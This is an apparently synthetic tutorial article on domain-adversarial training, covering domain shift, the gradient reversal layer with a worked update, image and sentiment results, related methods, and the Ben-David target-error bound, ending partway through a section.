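# Domain-Adversarial Training and Its Use in Fine-Tuning Language Models

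## What is domain shift, and what would a remedy look like?

Domain-adversarial training teaches a neural network to do a task while hiding, in its internal representation, which dataset an input came from. Engineers use it when they have labelled examples of one kind of data but need the network to work on another kind that is unlabelled. Researchers developed the method in the mid-2010s on image and product-review classifiers, and others have since applied it to language models. It addresses domain shift, a statistical difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on.

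Suppose a company trains a classifier on book reviews to decide whether the reviewer liked the product, then runs it on reviews of kitchen appliances. Someone who calls a novel "gripping" is praising it, so the classifier learns to treat the word as strong evidence of a positive review. In appliance reviews, "gripping" mostly describes tongs and handles, and is weak evidence of whether the buyer was happy. Conversely, "leaks" is a serious complaint about a kettle but probably refers to the plot of a spy thriller in a book review. *Domain Adaptation with Coupled Subspaces* (Blitzer, Foster and Kakade, 2011) gives similar examples for the same two products: "plot is very predictable" for books, and "leaking on my countertop" and "a breeze to clean up" for kitchen appliances.

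The accuracy lost to domain shift can be measured. Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira (2007), in *Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders*, studied sentiment classifiers on Amazon reviews of different product types because labelling text for every possible domain is impractical. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, trained a small network on 2,000 labelled reviews of one product type and tested it on another. The network classified 85.4% of kitchen reviews correctly when trained on electronics reviews, but only 77.8% when trained on book reviews. The test domain and the number of labels were the same, so the 7.6-point difference comes from the choice of training domain.

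Domain shift also occurs outside text. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, describe a hospital that installs a new MRI scanner. Its images differ from those of other machines because of the vendor, calibration and acquisition protocol, so software trained on the other machines' images performs badly on the new scanner's.

### The parts of a classifier

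A *domain* is a source of data with its own probability distribution. Here, the classifier learns from labeled book reviews, the *source domain*, and has to work on unlabeled kitchen reviews, the *target domain*.

A neural classifier has two parts. The *encoder* turns an input, such as the text of a review, into a vector of numbers called *features*. The *task head* takes the features and outputs a prediction, here the probability that the review is positive. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) writes the classifier as f = w ∘ φ, where φ is the encoder and w is the task head.

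Training needs a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label, so a probability of 90% gives a loss of 0.11 and a probability of 10% gives a loss of 2.30. The *gradient* lists, for every weight in the network, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. Over many examples, training repeatedly moves each weight θ a small step against its gradient, θ ← θ − μ ∂L/∂θ, where L is the loss and μ is the step size.

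Training only on labelled source data is called *source-only training*, and it is the baseline that any remedy has to beat. Adding more source data does not solve the problem. Kouw and Loog note that as a sample grows, its average loss converges to the expected loss on the distribution it came from. Extra book reviews therefore bring the network closer to the best possible classifier of book reviews, but they do not guarantee that it will classify kettle reviews well.

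### Three ways in which domains differ

The joint distribution of an input x and its label y factors in two ways, p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y), and Kouw and Loog sort the simple cases of domain shift by which factor changes.

- In *covariate shift*, the inputs p(x) change, but the same input still implies the same label probabilities p(y | x).
- In *label shift*, which they call prior shift, the proportions of the labels p(y) change, but reviews with a given label still look the same, so p(x | y) stays put.
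- In *conditional shift*, the relation between inputs and labels changes. Kouw and Loog use the name "concept shift" for the pure case, where p(y | x) changes and p(x) does not.

The table below uses invented numbers and represents each review only by whether it contains the word "gripping". The first column of numbers describes the book domain, and each of the others describes an imaginary kitchen domain that differs from it by one kind of shift. The last row gives the accuracy of a rule learned from books, which labels a review positive if it contains the word and negative if it doesn't.

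| Share of reviews (rounded) | Books | Covariate shift | Label shift | Conditional shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contain "gripping" | 20% | 4% | 10% | 20% |
| Positive overall | 50% | 42% | 20% | 40% |
| Positive, among those with "gripping" | 90% | 90% | 69% | 40% |
| Positive, among those without it | 40% | 40% | 14% | 40% |
| Contain "gripping", among positive reviews | 36% | 9% | 36% | 20% |
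| Contain "gripping", among negative reviews | 4% | 1% | 4% | 20% |
| Rule is correct | 66% | 61% | 84% | 56% |

Under covariate shift, the rule is still the best one available from this cue, but the cue appears less often. A standard correction gives each source review the weight p_T(x)/p_S(x), its probability in the target divided by its probability in the source. Book reviews with "gripping" would count 0.04/0.20 = 0.2 times and the rest 1.2 times, and calculating these weights requires no kitchen labels. Real networks can still fail here. *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (2023) attributes this to domain-specific features in the inputs whose correlation with the label is incidental. For instance, a network may rely on a well-loved novelist's name and neglect words like "excellent" that would have worked in both domains.

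Under label shift the word drops from 90% to 69% as evidence of a positive review, although happy customers use it exactly as often as before. There are just fewer of them. Lemberger and Panico (2020), in *A Primer on Domain Adaptation*, show the repair: multiply each predicted probability by the ratio of that label's share in the target to its share in the source, then rescale so that the results sum to one. For "gripping" this gives 0.9 × 0.2/0.5 = 0.36 for positive and 0.1 × 0.8/0.5 = 0.16 for negative, and 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16) = 0.69, as in the table. The target shares are unknown without labels, but an iteration can estimate them. Start with a guess, correct the predictions on unlabelled target reviews, take the average of the corrected predictions as the next guess, and repeat. (The 84% in the last row is less impressive than it looks, since answering "negative" every time would score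 80%.)

Conditional shift is the hardest kind to handle. "Gripping" no longer helps predict sentiment, and the rule now does worse than the 60% accuracy of always answering "negative". Unlabelled kitchen reviews don't reveal this change, because the word is exactly as common in them as in book reviews. Kouw and Loog conclude that adapting to pure conditional shift is impossible without labelled target data, because estimating how labels depend on inputs requires observing both together.

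Lemberger and Panico complain that the field has no agreed terminology. *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (2013), for example, reserves "conditional shift" for a change in p(x | y) while p(y) stays fixed. Here the term more broadly means any change in how inputs, or the features computed from them, relate to labels. That relation need not be deterministic. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) treats the label as a random draw given the input, which suits reviews because two people can write the same sentence and give different star ratings.

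Real pairs of domains usually mix these shifts, and Kouw and Loog warn that learning will then often be impossible unless the domains are related in a way that a method can exploit. Books and kitchen appliances seem to be related in this way. Blitzer and colleagues trained one predictor of star ratings on both product types and got a mean squared error of 1.38 on books, against 1.35 for a predictor trained on books alone. So a single rule can work for both nearly as well as a specialised one, presumably because the words around "gripping" make its meaning clear. The difficulty is finding that rule without labels for the kitchen reviews.

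Reweighting doesn't help much with that. The two product types share little vocabulary, and a classifier can't learn about countertops from book reviews that never mention them, however those reviews are weighted. When Blitzer and colleagues tried a reweighting method on the sentiment data, they saw no consistent improvement over source-only training. This is a good reason to look for a remedy in the features instead.

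### What data a remedy may use

Two problem settings recur in this literature, and they differ in what data is available during training. In *unsupervised domain adaptation*, the method trains on labelled source data and unlabelled target data, such as book reviews with ratings and kitchen product reviews without them. In *domain generalisation*, it trains on labelled data from one or, more usually, several source domains, and on no target data. For example, it might train on rated reviews of books, DVDs and electronics, then be tested on kitchen product reviews. *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025), a survey, makes the same distinction.

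Generalisation is harder than adaptation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that a method with no data from the test domain has to rely on some statistical regularity of the training domains also holding in the new one. Adaptation methods have access to the target inputs, although the last column of the table shows that inputs alone do not reveal everything. A company that can afford to label a few hundred kitchen reviews is in neither setting, and may do better to train on them.

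### Features that hide the domain

Suppose the encoder mapped "I couldn't put it down" and "a breeze to clean up" to nearly the same vector, one that meant roughly "the reviewer is pleased" and didn't record whether the product was a novel or a blender. A task head trained on features from book reviews would then receive familiar vectors from kitchen reviews. Features whose distribution is the same in every domain are *domain-invariant*, and researchers hope that a classifier trained on them in one domain will work in the others.

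Ganin and colleagues turned this into a training method. They added a third part to the network, a small classifier called the *domain discriminator*, which predicts from the features which domain an input came from. A gradient reversal layer flips the sign of the discriminator's gradient before it reaches the encoder, so the encoder learns to make the domains harder to tell apart. The resulting network is called a domain-adversarial neural network, or DANN.

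The idea that invariant features help is a hypothesis, and a result in one of its founding papers gives a reason for caution. In *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2006) trained a part-of-speech tagger on financial news and tested it on biomedical abstracts. They measured how well a linear classifier could separate the two domains, using the distance 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is the classifier's error. On the raw features the distance was 1.796, which means the classifier erred on about 5% of examples, and the tagger mislabeled 25.3% of the biomedical words. They then projected the features at random down to 200 dimensions. The distance fell to 0.223, which means the classifier erred on about 44% of examples, close to guessing, but the tagging error rose to 56.1%.

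The random projection had scrambled the parts of speech along with the domain, so the training loss on the source was 0.254, compared with 0.003 for the raw features. A third representation came from structural correspondence learning, an earlier method that describes each word by how often it appears alongside "pivot" features common to both domains. It hid the domain about as well as the random projection (0.211) but kept the source loss at 0.07, and the tagging error fell to 21.6%. Hiding the domain therefore helps only when the features keep the information the task needs. Checking this directly requires labels, which are available only for the source.

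In DANN's first results on books and kitchen products, Ganin and colleagues report 77.9% accuracy, against 77.8% for the same network without the discriminator. That difference is too small to be meaningful on a test set of a few thousand reviews. Across all twelve pairs of product types, the discriminator's effect ranged from a loss of 1.4 points (books to electronics) to a gain of 2.2 (DVDs to electronics). These networks were shallow and took counts of words and word pairs as input, so the results are weak evidence about deeper networks.

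### Two meanings of "adversarial"

Domain-adversarial training is called adversarial because two parts of the network, the encoder and the discriminator, have opposed objectives. Zhang and Gao (2019), in *Transfer Adaptation Learning*, trace this use of the word to generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces synthetic data and another learns to distinguish it from real data.

"Adversarial training" can also mean training on inputs designed to cause mistakes. Examples include an image with a faint pattern added, a sentence whose word vectors have been shifted slightly, and a prompt written to get round a chatbot's safeguards. The aim is to make the model robust to attacks or small changes in its input. This method uses no second domain or discriminator, and it does not require the features to hide where an input came from. Papers on language models use the same phrase for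 both methods, sometimes in the same experiment, so a report that "adversarial training" improved a language model may have nothing to do with domain invariance.

### Pretrained language models and fine-tuning

The review classifiers above learned from a few thousand examples. Engineers now usually start from a *pretrained language model*, a large network that has already learned to predict words in a huge body of text. Predicting words well takes a good deal of knowledge about grammar and the world, much of which is useful for other tasks. For example, the model will have been trained on text about leaking kettles well before it is trained on rated reviews.

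These models come in two main designs. An *encoder model* such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, learns by filling in blanked-out words. It uses the text on both sides of each gap and produces a vector for every word or word fragment. Adding a task head to those vectors gives the two-part classifier described earlier. A *generative decoder model*, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns to predict the next word fragment from the ones before it, and writes text by repeating this prediction. It can answer "positive" or "negative" in words, without a separate head.

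*Fine-tuning* continues the training of such a model on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose, such as 2,000 rated book reviews. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which takes a lot of memory and computation when there are billions of them. *LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation, reduces this burden by freezing each original weight matrix W and adding the product of two thin matrices to it, giving W + BA. Training changes only B and A. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million weights, a LoRA of rank 8 trains 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Any training signal meant to reshape the features, including a reversed gradient from a domain discriminator, can then change only those small matrices.

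## How does the gradient reversal layer train features that hide the domain?

In 2014, two groups proposed training an encoder against a domain discriminator. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) did this for deep image classifiers and introduced the gradient reversal layer. *Domain-Adversarial Neural Networks* (Ajakan, Germain and colleagues, 2014) used a smaller network, with a single hidden layer, for product reviews and named it DANN. Ajakan, Germain and colleagues started from an error bound in learning theory that favours features from which a classifier cannot identify the domain. The two groups merged their work in the 2015 paper by Ganin and colleagues.

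### Three modules and one objective

A DANN has an encoder with weights θ_f, a task head with weights θ_y and a domain discriminator with weights θ_d. Labelled book reviews pass through all three. Unlabelled kitchen reviews pass through only the encoder and the discriminator, because they have no ratings to train the task head on. The discriminator can learn from every review, since the engineer knows which dataset each one came from. After training, the engineer can discard the discriminator and use the encoder and task head as an ordinary classifier.

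The task loss L_y is the task head's average loss on the source reviews. The domain loss L_d is the discriminator's average loss on the source reviews plus its average loss on the target reviews. The method combines them into one objective:

E(θ_f, θ_y, θ_d) = L_y(θ_f, θ_y) − λ L_d(θ_f, θ_d)

Training adjusts the encoder and task-head weights to minimise E, and the discriminator weights to maximise it. Because L_d has a minus sign in front of it, the discriminator maximises E by classifying the domains as well as possible. The encoder weights that minimise E give the task head a low loss and the discriminator a high one. A solution is a *saddle point*, which is a minimum in some directions and a maximum in others.

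The reversal weight λ sets how much the domain loss counts relative to the task loss. At λ = 0.5, a change to the encoder lowers E if it adds less than half a unit of task loss for every unit of domain loss it adds. The encoder can gain only a limited amount this way, because a discriminator can always predict 50% for every example, which gives a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, on each. A well-trained discriminator's average loss therefore never exceeds ln 2, and it equals ln 2 when the features have the same distribution in both domains.

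### The updates and the layer

Ganin and Lempitsky search for the saddle point with three simultaneous updates, where μ is the learning rate (the step size):

- Task head: θ_y ← θ_y − μ ∂L_y/∂θ_y
- Discriminator: θ_d ← θ_d − μ ∂L_d/∂θ_d
- Encoder: θ_f ← θ_f − μ (∂L_y/∂θ_f − λ ∂L_d/∂θ_f)

The first two are ordinary gradient descent. The only unusual thing is the minus sign before λ in the third.

Without that minus sign, training the whole network on the joint loss L_y + λL_d would be ordinary multi-task training, and the encoder would learn features that help predict both the label and the domain. It might, for example, devote one feature to whether a review mentions countertops, because that helps the discriminator identify the domain. The domains would then be easier to tell apart than if the network had no discriminator.

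Training everything to minimise L_y − λL_d doesn't work either, because the discriminator would then learn to give wrong answers. A discriminator that calls every book review a kitchen review has a terrible loss, but the features still reveal the domain perfectly. The sign therefore has to change between the discriminator and the encoder, and the gradient reversal layer sits at exactly that point. It follows two rules:

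- Forward: R(f) = f, so the discriminator receives the features unchanged.
- Backward: dR/df = −λI, where I is the identity matrix, so the layer multiplies the gradient by −λ before passing it to the encoder.

No real function obeys both rules, since the derivative of f with respect to itself is I. Ganin and Lempitsky call the layer a "pseudo-function" for this reason. The layer still works because software for training neural networks computes gradients backwards, one layer at a time, and lets the programmer specify what each layer does in each direction. The discriminator comes after the reversal layer and gets the true gradient, while the encoder comes before it and gets the reversed one. The reversal layer has no weights.

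With the layer in place, the program adds the two losses and runs standard gradient descent. The 2015 paper's formula for this combined loss has a minus sign before the domain loss as well as a reversal layer inside it. Code that followed this formula literally would flip the sign twice for the encoder and once for the discriminator, so the encoder would learn to lower the domain loss and the discriminator to raise it, the opposite of what the method requires. The 2014 version has a plus sign and matches the updates above.

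### One update by hand

The smallest example has one weight in the encoder and one in the discriminator. Let the encoder be f = wx, and let the discriminator output σ(vf), its estimate of the probability that the input came from the source. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Start with w = 1, v = 1, λ = 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1, and ignore the task head for now. The input is a source example, x = 2, with domain label 1. (Ajakan and colleagues also label the source 1, whereas Ganin and Lempitsky label it 0. The choice makes no difference.)

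1. The feature is f = 1 × 2 = 2, and the discriminator outputs σ(2) = 0.881. Its loss is −ln 0.881 = 0.127.
2. The derivative of this loss with respect to vf is the output minus the label, 0.881 − 1 = −0.119.
3. For the discriminator's weight, the gradient is −0.119 × f = −0.238. Moving against it raises v to 1 + 0.1 × 0.238 = 1.024.
4. The gradient with respect to the feature is −0.119 × v = −0.119, using the old value of v. The reversal layer multiplies it by −0.5, which gives 0.060.
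5. For the encoder's weight, the gradient is 0.060 × x = 0.119. Moving against it lowers w to 1 − 0.1 × 0.119 = 0.988.

The same input now produces the feature 1.976, slightly closer to zero, where the discriminator would give both domains equal probability. The old discriminator would have given this feature an 87.8% probability of coming from the source, down from 88.1%. The updated discriminator gives 88.3%, because its own update raised the probability by more than the encoder's update lowered it. If the layer had passed on +0.5 times the gradient, as an ordinary joint loss would, w would have risen to 1.012 and the feature would have made the domain easier to identify.

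A target example at x = −2, with label 0, changes both weights in the same directions by the same amounts. If one step includes both examples, w falls to 0.976 and the distance between the two features shrinks from 4 to about 3.9. On its own, the reversed gradient would move w towards zero, where every input has the same feature, which would hide the domain completely but make the task impossible. In a full network, the task loss counters this by penalising the encoder for losing distinctions that the task head uses.

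### The schedule and a full training step

In their image experiments, Ganin and colleagues increased λ from zero during training:

λ = 2/(1 + exp(−10p)) − 1

Here p is the fraction of training completed. The reversal weight reaches 0.46 after a tenth of the training, 0.76 after a fifth and 0.99 at the halfway point. The reversal weight starts near zero because the discriminator is randomly initialized and its early gradients carry little information about which features reveal the domain. Reversing those gradients at full strength would disturb the encoder for no benefit.

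The schedule applied only to the encoder, while the discriminator trained at full strength from the beginning so that it would learn as fast as the task head. Ganin and colleagues did not tune the schedule, but it is still used. *Multi-source Multimodal Progressive Domain Adaption for Audio-Visual Deception Detection* (2025), on detecting lies from sound and video, uses the same formula, including the constant 10.

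One training step looks like this:

```
lam = 2 / (1 + exp(-10 * p)) - 1
xs, ys = batch of source inputs and their labels
xt     = batch of target inputs

fs, ft = encoder(xs), encoder(xt)
task_loss   = loss(task_head(fs), ys)
domain_loss = loss(discriminator(reverse(fs, lam)), "source")
            + loss(discriminator(reverse(ft, lam)), "target")

compute gradients of task_loss + domain_loss
move every weight a small step against its gradient
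```

The function `reverse` is the gradient reversal layer. Ganin and colleagues used batches of 128 images, half from each domain.

For the review classifiers, they kept λ fixed during training and chose it from nine values between 0.01 and 1. Measuring accuracy on the target would have required the missing labels, so they used *reverse validation*. To test a value of λ for books and kitchen products, they trained a DANN from books to kitchen and used it to label the kitchen reviews. They then trained a second DANN from these machine-labelled kitchen reviews to books and measured its error on held-back book reviews. If the first network had labelled the kitchen reviews badly, the second would probably do badly on books. The value chosen most often was about 0.31.

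### Results on images

Ganin and colleagues began with a toy problem of two interlocking crescents of points, one for each label. The source had 150 points in each crescent, and the target was a fresh, unlabeled sample rotated by 35 degrees. An ordinary network with 15 hidden neurons classified the source correctly but made mistakes on the target. A DANN of the same size classified both correctly. The ordinary network also had a discriminator, but its gradient didn't reach the encoder, so the difference came from the reversed gradient.

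They then tested deeper networks on images. MNIST is a standard set of handwritten digits on plain backgrounds, and MNIST-M blends those digits into patches of colour photographs. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers taken from the street. They generated the synthetic numbers, about 500,000 images, from Windows fonts, varying the position, colour and blur. For traffic signs, the source was 100,000 synthetic images and the target was GTSRB, which contains real photographs of 43 types of sign.

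The Office dataset has 31 object categories, such as keyboards and filing cabinets, in three domains: Amazon product images, webcam photos and digital SLR photos. Its largest domain has only 2,817 images, so here they fine-tuned AlexNet, a network already trained on the large ImageNet collection. The last column of the table gives the share of the gap between source-only training and training on target labels that DANN closed.

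| Source → target | Source-only | DANN | Trained on target labels | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → MNIST-M | 52.3% | 76.7% | 96.0% | 56% |
| Synthetic numbers → SVHN | 86.7% | 91.1% | 92.2% | 80% |
| SVHN → MNIST | 54.9% | 73.9% | 99.4% | 43% |
| MNIST → SVHN | about 25% | no improvement | not given | none |
| Synthetic signs → GTSRB | 79.0% | 88.7% | 99.8% | 46% |
| Office: Amazon → webcam | 64.2% | 73.0% | not given | – |
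| Office: SLR → webcam | 96.1% | 96.4% | not given | – |
| Office: webcam → SLR | 97.8% | 99.2% | not given | – |

These gains are much larger than those on reviews. Adding photographic backgrounds to digits changes the pixels a great deal but leaves the shapes alone, so features based on shape would work in both domains. The 80% for synthetic numbers somewhat overstates the improvement, because source-only training was already within six points of the best result. On the two Office pairs that involve only cameras, source-only training left very little room for improvement.

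Adaptation from MNIST to SVHN clearly failed, and Ganin and colleagues knew of no other unsupervised method that succeeded. They suggest that results differ between the two directions because SVHN is more varied, so a network trained on it produces features in which the two datasets already overlap a good deal, while a network trained on MNIST keeps them well apart. If that is right, the discriminator helps complete an alignment that has already partly happened, and is less useful when the domains start with little in common.

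The exact sizes of these gains are uncertain because the 2014 and 2015 papers report different numbers for the same four successful pairs of digit and sign datasets. The gain on SVHN → MNIST rose from 11.9 points in the first paper to 19.0 in the second, while the gain on traffic signs fell from 14.7 to 9.7. DANN beat source-only training on all four pairs in both papers, but differences of three or four points between methods may not be reliable.

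Adding ten real labelled examples of each traffic sign to the synthetic ones, while keeping the unlabelled real images for the discriminator, gave a lower error than using either the labelled or the unlabelled real images without the other. The method also worked on a task other than classification, matching photographs of the same pedestrian from different cameras. It improved the matching in all eight pairs of datasets that Ganin and colleagues tried.

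Later tests on Office images show more modest gains. *SKADA-Bench* (2024) reports an average accuracy over six pairs of 79% for DANN, compared with 77% for source-only training and 95% for training on target labels. On two of the six pairs, DANN was a point worse than source-only training. *Simulations of Common Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Algorithms for Image Classification* (2025) reports a larger gain. On a newer version of the dataset with an added synthetic domain, DANN improved on a plain ResNet-50, a deeper successor to AlexNet, by 9.4%, more than any other method in the comparison. However, its figures use the highest target accuracy each network reached during training, which can't be identified without target labels.

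How much adaptation helps also depends on the encoder. *UDA-Bench* (2024) compared adaptation methods on a shift from artistic images to product images, and the best methods' relative gain over source-only training fell from 18% with ResNet-50 to 8% with Swin, a newer design. Researchers still use DANN with older networks such as ResNet-50. *Domain-Adversarial Adaptation from MURA to In-House Radiographs* (2026) attaches a gradient reversal layer to a ResNet-50 to detect elbow fractures on X-rays from a new source. It also reweights the domain loss so that the larger dataset doesn't dominate the reversed gradient. Like the 2025 comparison, it uses labelled target images to decide which version of the network to keep.

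### Results on reviews

In the Amazon experiments, the DANN was trained on 2,000 unlabelled target reviews as well as the labelled source reviews. Across the twelve pairs of product types, it beat the same network without a discriminator on nine, tied on one and lost on two, but the average gain was only 0.2 percentage points. Ganin and colleagues calculated a probability of 0.87 that DANN was the better method. This probability concerns which method wins more often, so it can be high even when the advantage is too small to matter. They did not report the accuracy of networks trained on target labels.

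The result depended somewhat on how the experimenters chose the settings. In their earlier study, Ajakan and colleagues selected λ and the network size using 100 labelled target reviews, whereas the 2015 paper used reverse validation. The average gain in the earlier study was nearly 0.4 points, and on books → electronics DANN gained 0.5 points instead of losing 1.4 as it did in the 2015 paper.

DANN did better when trained on features from *marginalized stacked denoising autoencoders* (mSDA), which learn without labels to reconstruct reviews from both domains after parts of the text are removed. Using these features raised the ordinary network's average accuracy by about four points, from 76.1% to 80.3%. Adding the discriminator raised it by about one more point, to 81.3%, with gains of 4.1 points on DVDs → electronics and 3.4 on books → electronics.

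The researchers also compared the features by the distance 2(1 − 2ε) from the previous section, which they call the *proxy A-distance*. The mSDA features transferred much better than the raw word counts even though their distance was larger, meaning that they made the domains easier to tell apart. Adding the discriminator then reduced the distance and improved accuracy a little further. Hiding the domain may have helped, but most of the improvement came from the mSDA features.

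### Two early relatives

*Maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, measures how far apart two sets of features are with a formula instead of a discriminator. Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Domain Confusion*, used the simplest version, the distance between the average source feature vector and the average target one. They added λ times its square to the task loss, and warned that too large a λ squeezes all the points together. Equal averages don't guarantee equal distributions. For example, source features at −1 and 1 have the same average as target features at −3 and 3. Long, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks*, dealt with this by using a *kernel*, a function that scores how similar two vectors are, such as k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/γ), where γ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. If s and s′ are random source features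 and t and t′ random target features, then MMD² = E[k(s, s′)] + E[k(t, t′)] − 2E[k(s, t)], where E means the average. This adds the average similarity within each domain and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. With a suitable kernel, it is zero only if the distributions are identical. Applying it to the top three layers of AlexNet raised average accuracy over six Office pairs from 70.1% to 72.9%. On Amazon → webcam, accuracy rose from 61.6% to 68.5%, compared with DANN's 73.0%. There is no discriminator to train, but the method is still slightly adversarial, because Long and colleagues adjust a mixture of kernels to make the domains as distinguishable as possible.

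*Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation* (Tzeng, Saenko and colleagues, 2017) introduces ADDA, which keeps the discriminator but gives each domain its own encoder. ADDA first trains an encoder and task head on labelled source images. It then freezes that encoder and trains a copy on target images until a discriminator can't distinguish the copy's target features from the frozen encoder's source features. At test time, target images go through the new encoder and the original task head. ADDA also replaces the reversed gradient, which can vanish when the discriminator becomes accurate too early. The target encoder instead minimises −log D(f), where D(f) is the discriminator's estimated probability that a target feature came from the source, so it trains as if the domain label were flipped. Between MNIST and USPS, another set of handwritten digits, ADDA reached 89.4% accuracy in one direction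 and 90.1% in the other. Gradient reversal reached 77.1% and 73.0%, and source-only training reached 75.2% and 57.1%. On SVHN → MNIST, ADDA's lead over gradient reversal was only about two points. The flipped labels may not be the main reason for these gains, since Ganin and Lempitsky had tried them with a shared encoder and seen no significant improvement. In a harder test, from colour photographs of objects to depth images, ADDA raised average accuracy from 13.9% to 21.1%, compared with 46.8% for training on target labels. Accuracy on one category, counters, rose from 2.9% to 44.7%, but three other categories stayed at zero and two got worse.

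## What does the theory guarantee about error on the target domain?

In the experiments so far, DANN helped a great deal on some pairs of domains and hardly at all on others. The error bound that inspired the method helps explain this variation. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that every classifier h in a class H satisfies

e_T(h) ≤ e_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T) + η

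Here e_S(h) and e_T(h) are the source error and target error, the shares of source and target examples that h misclassifies. H is the set of classifiers the engineer chooses from, for example all linear classifiers on word counts. The theorem covers tasks with two labels, such as classifying reviews as positive or negative.

The last term, η, is the *ideal joint error*, the lowest total error that one classifier in H could reach on both domains:

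η = min over h in H of [e_S(h) + e_T(h)]

Let h* be the classifier that reaches this minimum. If h* misclassifies 12% of book reviews and 13% of kitchen reviews, then η = 0.25. (Many papers write λ for this quantity, which has nothing to do with the reversal weight.)

The middle term contains the *HΔH-divergence*, which measures how different the domains look to classifiers in H:

d_HΔH(S, T) = 2 × max over h, h′ in H of |Pr_S[h(x) ≠ h′(x)] − Pr_T[h(x) ≠ h′(x)]|

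Any two classifiers disagree at some rate on source inputs and at some rate on target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest difference between those rates that any pair produces. Suppose one classifier labels a review positive if it contains "excellent", and another does so if it contains "excellent" or "gripping". They disagree on exactly the reviews that contain "gripping" but not "excellent". If these make up 15% of book reviews and 3% of kitchen reviews, the divergence is at least 2 × 0.12 = 0.24. Half the divergence always lies between 0 and 1, like an error rate. Calculating the divergence requires no labels.

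A more obvious measure is the *total variation*, the largest difference between the two domains in the probability of any set of inputs. Ben-David and colleagues also prove a bound using total variation, but it is less useful because no finite sample is enough to estimate total variation accurately for arbitrary distributions. Total variation also includes differences that can't affect the output of any classifier in H, such as how often a review's length is a prime number.

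### Deriving the bound

Let e_S(h, h′) and e_T(h, h′) be the shares of source and target inputs on which two classifiers h and h′ disagree. The proof relies on a triangle inequality, e(a, b) ≤ e(a, c) + e(c, b), which holds because if a and b give different answers to a yes-or-no question, c must differ from one of them. The true labels can take the place of a, b or c.

1. If h misclassifies a target review, then either h* misclassifies it too or the two classifiers disagree about it. So e_T(h) ≤ e_T(h*) + e_T(h, h*).
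2. By the definition of the divergence, moving from target to source changes the disagreement rate by at most half the divergence. So e_T(h, h*) ≤ e_S(h, h*) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T).
3. If h and h* disagree about a source review, one of them is wrong. So e_S(h, h*) ≤ e_S(h) + e_S(h*).

Combining these gives e_T(h) ≤ e_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T) + e_S(h*) + e_T(h*), and the last two terms add up to η.

### Estimating the divergence with a domain classifier

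If two classifiers disagree more often on books than on kitchen products, we can guess an example's domain by choosing "book" when they disagree and "kitchen" when they agree. The larger the difference in their disagreement rates, the better the guesses. This connects the bound to the domain discriminator, which also guesses the domain. If no rule of this kind beats chance, the divergence is zero.

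Ben-David and colleagues work this out for a simpler quantity, the *H-divergence*, which uses single classifiers instead of pairs. They take the classifier in H that best separates the domains and add its error rate on source examples to its error rate on target examples. They then subtract this sum from 1 and double the result. When the two samples are the same size, the sum is twice the overall error ε, so the result is 2(1 − 2ε), the proxy A-distance. Ganin and colleagues estimate ε by training a linear classifier or a small neural network on part of the mixed data and measuring its error on the rest.

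| Domain classifier's error ε | Proxy A-distance | Contribution to the bound (half) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (guessing) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

The proxy tends to be too low, so a bound computed from it may not hold. Finding the best linear domain classifier is computationally intractable in general, so a trained one may miss differences that a better one would find. Even the exact H-divergence is normally smaller than the HΔH-divergence, because pairs of classifiers can pick out more complicated sets of inputs than single classifiers can. A domain classifier that does no better than chance is therefore encouraging but doesn't prove that the middle term is zero.

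### How loose is the bound?

If a classifier misclassifies 15% of book reviews, a domain classifier errs on 25% of examples, and η is 0.25 as above, the bound is 0.15 + 0.50 + 0.25 = 0.90, which guarantees only 10% accuracy on kitchen reviews. In practice, source-only training from books to kitchen products gave 77.8% accuracy. Even if the domain classifier erred on 45% of examples, the bound would be 0.50, the error rate of random guessing.

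The bound is this loose because it allows for the worst case at every step. The second step uses the pair of classifiers whose disagreement changes most between domains, which may have little in common with h and h*. The third step allows for h and h* never making the same mistake, but two sentiment classifiers will probably both misclassify some sarcastic text.

Estimating the divergence from a sample weakens the guarantee further. The full theorem adds a correction of 4√[(2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m], where m is the number of unlabelled examples from each domain, δ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails, and v is the *VC dimension* of H, the largest number of points that its classifiers can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers on 1,600 word counts, v is 1,601. With 5,500 reviews from each domain and δ = 0.05, the correction is 9.3, although an error rate cannot exceed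 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 98 million reviews from each domain.

Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that their sentiment data is far too small for meaningful numerical guarantees, so they use the theory to compare domains instead. With clothing reviews as the target, a source that was easier to tell apart from the target generally led to a higher target error. The theory was also useful for deciding how to combine source data with labelled target data. For their linear classifiers and a typical distance between domains, a related bound implies that source data stops being useful once there are about 3,130 labelled target reviews, however much source data is available. When they varied the weight on the target reviews, the weights that minimised an approximate version of the bound also gave low test error.

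### What the discriminator's loss measures

The bound also applies to learned features if we replace each review with its feature vector and let H be the set of possible task heads. DANN lowers the source error by training on labels and tries to lower the divergence by training the encoder against the discriminator.

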